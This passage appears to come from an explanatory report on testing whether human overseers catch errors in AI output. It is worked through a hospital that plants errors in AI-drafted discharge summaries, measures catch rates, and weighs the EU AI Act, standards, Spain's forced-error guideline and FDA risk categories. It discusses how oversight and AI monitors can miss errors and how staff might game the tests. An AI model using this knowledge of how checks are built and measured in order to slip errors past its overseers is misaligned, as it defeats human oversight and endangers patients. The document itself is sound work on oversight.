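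The greatest danger is that a planted error reaches a patient. When airports test screeners with a planted gun, the gun exists only on the screen. The hospital should likewise keep the original draft in the record and show the altered copy only to the overseer. Whatever the overseer decides, the software then deletes the copy, reveals the planted error and asks the overseer to check the original. The hospital can test this process with invented patients before using it on real ones. By the earlier rule of thumb, 3,000 runs without a failure would rule out failure rates above about 0.1%, or one failed removal every two years.

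People can also act outside the software. A nurse who sees a planted overdose might phone a doctor, who then changes the patient's actual prescription. The software should show that the error was planted as soon as the nurse flags it, and someone on duty should be able to tell callers whether an error was planted. The hospital should not plant errors in urgent cases, where even a short delay could do harm.

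Planted errors may change how overseers treat real ones. A doctor who finds a real overdose might assume it is a test and sign the draft, expecting the software to remove it. The hospital should tell overseers to correct every error they find. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat.

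Before planting errors, the hospital should tell overseers that it will do so, roughly how often, and who will see the results. It should agree the plan with staff representatives and have an ethics committee decide what to tell patients. Staff consent also has practical value. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2018) found that introducing threat image projection (TIP) at an Italian airport had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

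Using the results for discipline would also encourage doctors to game the test. They might look for signs of a planted error, such as a recent editing time, or object to any draft that looks unusual. The hospital can give altered and ordinary drafts the same timestamps, replace the planted errors regularly, and have clinicians check a sample of objections to see whether false alarms are rising.

The added workload for overseers is modest. Checking 500 original drafts again would take about 38 hours a year at the usual four minutes per draft for doctors and six for nurses. Preparing the errors would probably take longer, at 125 hours if each took 15 minutes.

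The hospital also has to decide where in the process to plant the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws across all their AI agents' work and measure the share that neither AI monitors nor people find. The hospital could similarly plant errors before its automatic warnings run, to measure how many dangerous errors get past both the warnings and the overseers.

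### Why override rates and incident counts are not enough

Most organisations would rather use data they already have, such as the override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change or reject. But this figure mixes catches with false alarms:

override rate = (prevalence × catch rate) + (1 − prevalence) × (false alarm rate).

If 2% of drafts contain dangerous errors, overseers who catch 95% of those errors and wrongly object to 5% of safe drafts override 6.8% of all drafts. Overseers who catch only 50% of the errors and wrongly object to 5.9% of safe drafts have the same override rate. A fall in the rate could mean either that the AI system has improved or that the overseers have become less careful.

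A low incident count is weak evidence that overseers catch most errors, because it leaves out every error that nobody notices. A hospital would receive five reports a year if overseers missed 50 dangerous errors and other staff reported one in ten, but also if overseers missed 200 and staff reported one in 40. Reports can also arrive late. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a live AI agent system in which people took between 13 hours and 60 days to discover failures that looked plausible.

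### Reviewing a random sample a second time

To estimate how many real errors overseers miss, the hospital can have other clinicians check a random sample of the drafts that overseers let through. These clinicians should check each draft against the chart without seeing what the first overseer did. They should do so soon after release, so that the hospital can correct a dangerous summary and warn whoever received it.

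In three months, overseers check 12,500 drafts and object to 850 of them. Clinicians compare those 850 with the charts and confirm that overseers caught a dangerous error in 230. They then check 1,000 of the 11,650 drafts that overseers let through and find two dangerous errors. The estimates are:

missed errors = 11,650 × 2/1,000 ≈ 23

catch rate = 230 / (230 + 23) ≈ 91%.

Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 73% to 99%. If the same results continued for a year, the clinicians would find eight errors in 4,000 drafts, and the interval would narrow to between 83% and 96%. At six minutes per draft, those second reviews would take 400 hours. The hospital could get a more precise estimate from the same hours by sampling more heavily from drafts that overseers signed unusually fast, as long as it corrects for the uneven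 sampling when calculating the catch rate.

The second reviewers will miss some errors too. The hospital can estimate how many by adding original drafts that contain errors the first overseers caught. If the second reviewers find 80% of those errors, the estimate of 93 missed errors a year rises to 116 (93/0.8), and the catch rate falls from 91% to 89%. The true catch rate is probably even lower, because errors that one careful person missed tend to be harder for the next to spot.

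An AI reviewer could let the hospital check a larger sample of drafts. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found surprisingly little correlation between the errors that different language models catch, so a model from another company might find some that both the drafting system and the doctors missed. Clinicians would still have to check a random sample of the drafts that the AI reviewer passed, because otherwise the hospital couldn't estimate how many errors the reviewer had missed too.

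## Reporting the result and meeting legal requirements

Patients, regulators and other hospitals can use the hospital's result only if they can judge it without having watched the test. An outsider can't judge a claim like "Our doctors catch 95% of AI errors" without knowing which doctors took part, which errors they looked for and how much time they had.

### What the report should contain

| Part of the report | What the hospital should include |
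|---|---|
| Intended use | The version of the AI system, the documents it drafts, and what the hospital relies on overseers to stop |
| Overseers | Who took part, how the hospital recruited them, and their normal workload, time and authority |
| Critical tasks | The dangerous errors they have to catch, and what counts as a catch |
| Test errors | The number of each kind, their source, their prevalence, and how experts confirmed the right answers |
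| Criteria | The required catch rate, the limit on false alarms and the number of trials, with proof of when the hospital chose them |
| Results | Catches, misses and false alarms for each user group and kind of error, with confidence intervals |
| Misses | Every miss and close call, with its root cause and the harm it could do |
| Corrections | Each change, and the evidence that it works |
| Residual risk | How many dangerous errors will probably still get through, and why the hospital accepts them |
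| Conditions | The staffing, software and workload for which the result holds |

The conclusion should come before all of this. In a sample statement that Fiala and Maiorana showed to device makers, the first paragraph gives the conclusion and the second summarises the evaluation.

The hospital can file its test plan with the ethics committee before the first session to prove that it set the criteria in advance. It should also list every validation test it has started, including any it abandoned, since a hospital that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck. An auditor should be able to inspect the test drafts, but the hospital shouldn't publish them, because future participants might read them.

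### Conclusions for a failed test and a passed retest

The hospital could report its first test like this:

> Our overseers did not meet our criterion. Fifteen doctors and 15 nurses caught 108 of the 120 dangerous errors that we planted in AI-drafted discharge summaries, or 90% (95% confidence interval 81% to 95%). We had decided beforehand that the whole interval must lie above 95%. The doctors caught 57 of 60 errors and the nurses 51 of 60. Together they wrongly objected to 5% of correct summaries, within our limit of 10%. Nine of the 12 missed errors were omissions. In five cases the overseer never opened the source record. One nurse released a faulty summary by pressing a misleading button, and three others did the same but recalled the summary in time. We are correcting these flaws. At these catch rates, about 80 dangerous errors a year would get past our overseers, more than the 50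 we can accept. The true number is probably higher, because errors are rarer on the wards than in the test and so easier to miss. Our staff will write discharge summaries without the AI system until overseers meet the criterion in a new test.

A manager might prefer to write that overseers "caught nine out of ten errors and will receive further training". That could all be true, but a reader would think the result was a success.

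For the retest, the hospital wants a separate result for each group. It gives 60 doctors four planted errors each and all 15 of its nurses 16 each, which makes 240 trials per group. Its report might conclude:

> Our doctors and nurses met our criterion for summaries drafted by version 4 of the AI system. The doctors caught 237 of 240 planted errors (98.8%, interval 95.4% to 99.7%) and the nurses caught 238 of 240 (99.2%, interval 97.0% to 99.8%). The doctors wrongly objected to 4% of correct summaries and the nurses to 5%. We found no practicable change that would have prevented any of the five misses. At these rates, about 11 dangerous errors a year will get past our overseers, and possibly as many as 40. None of the 194 false alarms added a dangerous error to a summary, but a test of this size can't rule out about 30 such errors a year. Our overseers also can't catch a mistake that is in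 both the patient's record and the draft. The result holds while doctors have four minutes per draft and nurses have six. For nurses, it covers only the 15 we tested. One test draft in ten contained a dangerous error, compared with about one in 50 on the wards, so overseers may catch a smaller share there. Clinicians will recheck a random sample of released summaries, and we will decide whether to retest whenever the AI system, the screen, the staff or the workload changes.

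The nurses' interval is narrower partly because every nurse took part, so the hospital doesn't have to allow for differences between the nurses it tested and the rest. The pessimistic figures of 40 and 30 add up to 70, more than the 50 errors the hospital can accept. Both are unlikely to be true at once, but the hospital should still look for harmful changes when it rechecks released summaries.

### What Article 14 requires

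Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is usually the developer, has to supply the system in such a way that overseers are able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
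- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it doesn't prescribe a catch rate, a sample size or a test with users. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different roles people play in AI systems, interprets this as requiring more than a person's presence, but says a threshold is hard to set when nobody has established what is "safe enough". The hospital's limit is 50 missed errors, but a regulator could reasonably choose a different one.

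The Act's provision on automation bias is particularly weak. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. For example, a doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss the 50 mg at the end of a long shift.

The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German technology association, describes the related duties that other parts of the Act give each of them. The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures in its technical documentation. The deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend the system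 if risks or malfunctions arise. A provider could therefore test its review screen with doctors from several hospitals, but only the hospital using the system can find out how its own doctors perform with 12 on duty and phone calls interrupting them. Article 14 doesn't expressly require either test.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt an organisation from these duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission's position is that a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions.

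The rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the Digital Omnibus amendments, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A tool that only drafts discharge summaries might belong to neither class, depending on its intended purpose, but the hospital would still have the same practical reason to test its overseers.

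### Standards and Spain's guideline

Technical standards may eventually make "effectively" more precise. If the EU adopts a standard as a harmonised standard under the Act, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

The European standard on human oversight is now being drafted as Part 3 of EN 18229, prEN 18229-3. Older guidance refers to EN 18229-1, but the May 2026 draft of that part, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. According to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, the draft of Part 3 appeared on August 7, 2026, and public comment closed on October 7.

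DIN's published contents list for Part 3 includes "Testing for automation bias", along with clauses on reaction times, overload and reaching a safe state. The testing clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for rules on participants, planted errors or sample sizes. The standard is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a hospital that buys a system may still have to design its own test.

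The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, offers all types of organisation guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) was a draft open to public comment until February 16, 2026.

Spain has gone further on testing. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guideline that recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the AI system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test the people who will oversee it. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise, and analyses how people respond. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.

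This is close to a validation test with planted errors, and the definition of a catch is as strict as the hospital's. But the guideline sets no pass mark or number of participants and doesn't mention false alarms. Its list of 32 documents includes the provider's manual for the forced error mode, but no record of how many errors overseers caught. A deployer whose doctors missed half of the wrong doses could therefore produce every listed document without reporting it.

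AESIA would also restrict forced errors to test environments, because they could cause real errors in live use. That rules out planting errors in live summaries, even with the safeguards the hospital would use. A hospital that followed the guideline could still recheck a random sample of released summaries.

The guideline usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that someone who monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who has to take part in every decision. Either could be right, depending on the task. An organisation could test both arrangements with the same planted errors and compare how much harm each fails to prevent.

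### Checklists or experiments

Most current methods for checking compliance inspect a company's oversight arrangements more than they test whether overseers catch errors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides questions for companies that use AI in hiring, such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place and whether overseers have adequate training. These questions are sensible and can expose problems, but a company could answer all of them well while its recruiters approve every ranking the system produces.

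*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to verify the Act's requirements and classifies each as either a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test that produces empirical evidence. All seven methods for human agency and oversight are controls, whereas five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. An assessor who followed the list would stress-test the software but only confirm that a person can override it. One of the oversight controls is to check whether operators are able to supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an assessor could do properly only by watching them.

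These lists illustrate a concern that Langer and colleagues raised in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, that oversight may pass a cheap checklist and still not work. Checklists can also grow without limit, because an auditor could always add another item about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. But experiments are costly and specific to their setting, so they suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist's result isn't clear enough.

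That trigger would have failed at the hospital. The doctors there had the chart, the authority to edit and named responsibility for each draft, so a checklist could have given a clear pass. The nurses' misleading button would probably have passed too, since it existed and worked. Checklists are most dangerous when their results are clear but wrong, and nobody would order the experiment in those cases.

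The combination works better if the hospital starts with the checklist and then decides whether to run an experiment based on the possible harm. A checklist can cheaply reveal obvious problems, such as too little time per draft, and the hospital should fix those before paying for a validation test. If the checklist reveals no problems and a missed error could kill someone, the hospital should run the experiment.

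The staff time these tests take is still a serious objection. Overseers spent 100 hours checking drafts in the hospital's first test and 400 in the retest. If preparation, interviews and analysis took another 500 hours, the two tests would total about 1,000 hours. That is roughly a quarter of the 3,800 hours or so that the hospital's overseers already spend checking AI drafts each year. This seems reasonable, because without testing the hospital would keep spending those hours without knowing whether the checking works.

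The objection is stronger for a clinic with three doctors and 2,000 summaries a year. At four minutes per summary, the doctors spend about 130 hours a year on checking. The smallest test requires them to catch 59 errors without a miss. If 10% of the test drafts contained an error, it would take about 40 hours, not counting preparation, and good overseers would often fail it. Several clinics could share the test drafts, or the vendor could supply them through something like Spain's forced error mode. But a good result elsewhere wouldn't show that these three doctors catch errors. A small test of their own could at least reveal a serious weakness, and the clinic should claim only that it tested for one.

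### Evidence before reliance

Ben Green studies governments' use of algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to support its proposed form of oversight with empirical evidence and submit its case to public review.

Green's two reasons are that research suggests people are poor at the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies then make flawed algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants' risk, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can't change any decision, and that if it can, there was little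 evidence that judges' discretion would correct its errors.

Oversight can also shift blame onto the people operating a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the leaders who chose such a system and the vendors who built it more responsible than the people operating it. For the same reason, the hospital's chief executive should sign its test report, and the report should trace missed errors to screens and workloads without naming doctors.

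Green's evidence may not apply everywhere. Much of it comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. But a doctor can check a discharge summary against the patient's chart, which is usually easier than writing the summary. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight, and calls the size of the improvement an open empirical question. These points weaken the prediction that oversight will fail, but an institution would still need a test to know whether its own oversight works.

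Another reply is that nobody can perfect oversight before using it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an expert seminar thought effectiveness could only be achieved iteratively. That is probably true of the last few percentage points of effectiveness, and some habits develop only after months of use. But a hospital can run a simulated test before launch and then a pilot in which a second person checks every summary, so it gains experience without relying on oversight it hasn't yet validated.

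The most difficult reply is that doctors writing summaries by hand might produce more dangerous ones. With the overseers from its first test, the hospital estimated that about 125 dangerous summaries a year would go out, including errors that overseers might add. If doctors writing by hand produced 200 a year, refusing to use the AI system until its oversight passed would harm patients. The hospital could then justify the system by comparing the whole process with handwritten summaries, but not by claiming that its overseers catch nearly every dangerous error.

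Green also warns against judging oversight by how often people agree with the algorithm. Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if they agree too often. But when errors are rare, even a perfect overseer agrees with nearly every draft, so a quota for disagreement would force that overseer to raise false alarms. Green cites substantial evidence that people's overrides tend to do more harm than good.

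### Matching the evidence to the risk

Demanding a full validation test for every use of AI would be wasteful. The FDA faced a similar problem with device makers, and its guidance of May 2026 sorts their applications into three categories. The Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) describes the guidance as a non-binding, "risk-based framework", which the agency has applied since August 1, 2026. A maker answers up to four questions:

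1. Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training or labelling? If not, the maker submits a conclusion and a short summary (Category 1).
3. Does a new device involve critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, the maker submits a written rationale (Category 2).
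4. Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls, does the FDA need new validation data? If not, a rationale is again enough. If so, the maker submits a full report with a validation test (Category 3).

Fiala and Maiorana give the example of an implanted infusion pump with a larger reservoir. The labels and software change, but doctors program the pump and calculate doses as before. The changes don't affect any critical task, so the maker submits a rationale.

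An organisation that uses AI could grade its evidence in a similar way:

| What depends on the overseer | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error could not do serious harm | Notes of routine staff meetings | A short statement of the reason |
| A missed error could do serious harm, but another proven safeguard would prevent it | A database agent whose deletions the company can reverse for 30 days | A completed checklist, a written rationale and a test of the other safeguard |
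| The overseer is the main protection against serious harm | AI-drafted discharge summaries | A full report of a validation test |

Two of the FDA's questions need changing for this purpose. Question 2 should also cover whether the AI system's errors have changed, because a new model can make oversight harder without changing the user interface. Question 4 should give less weight to a good history, because five years without complaints may mean that the overseers are good or that nobody found the errors.

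People can disagree about how to apply any such system. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency and device makers will likely disagree at times about whether a device needs validation data. A hospital that classifies its own AI systems has an interest in choosing the cheaper category, so the managers who bought a system shouldn't decide how much evidence its oversight needs.
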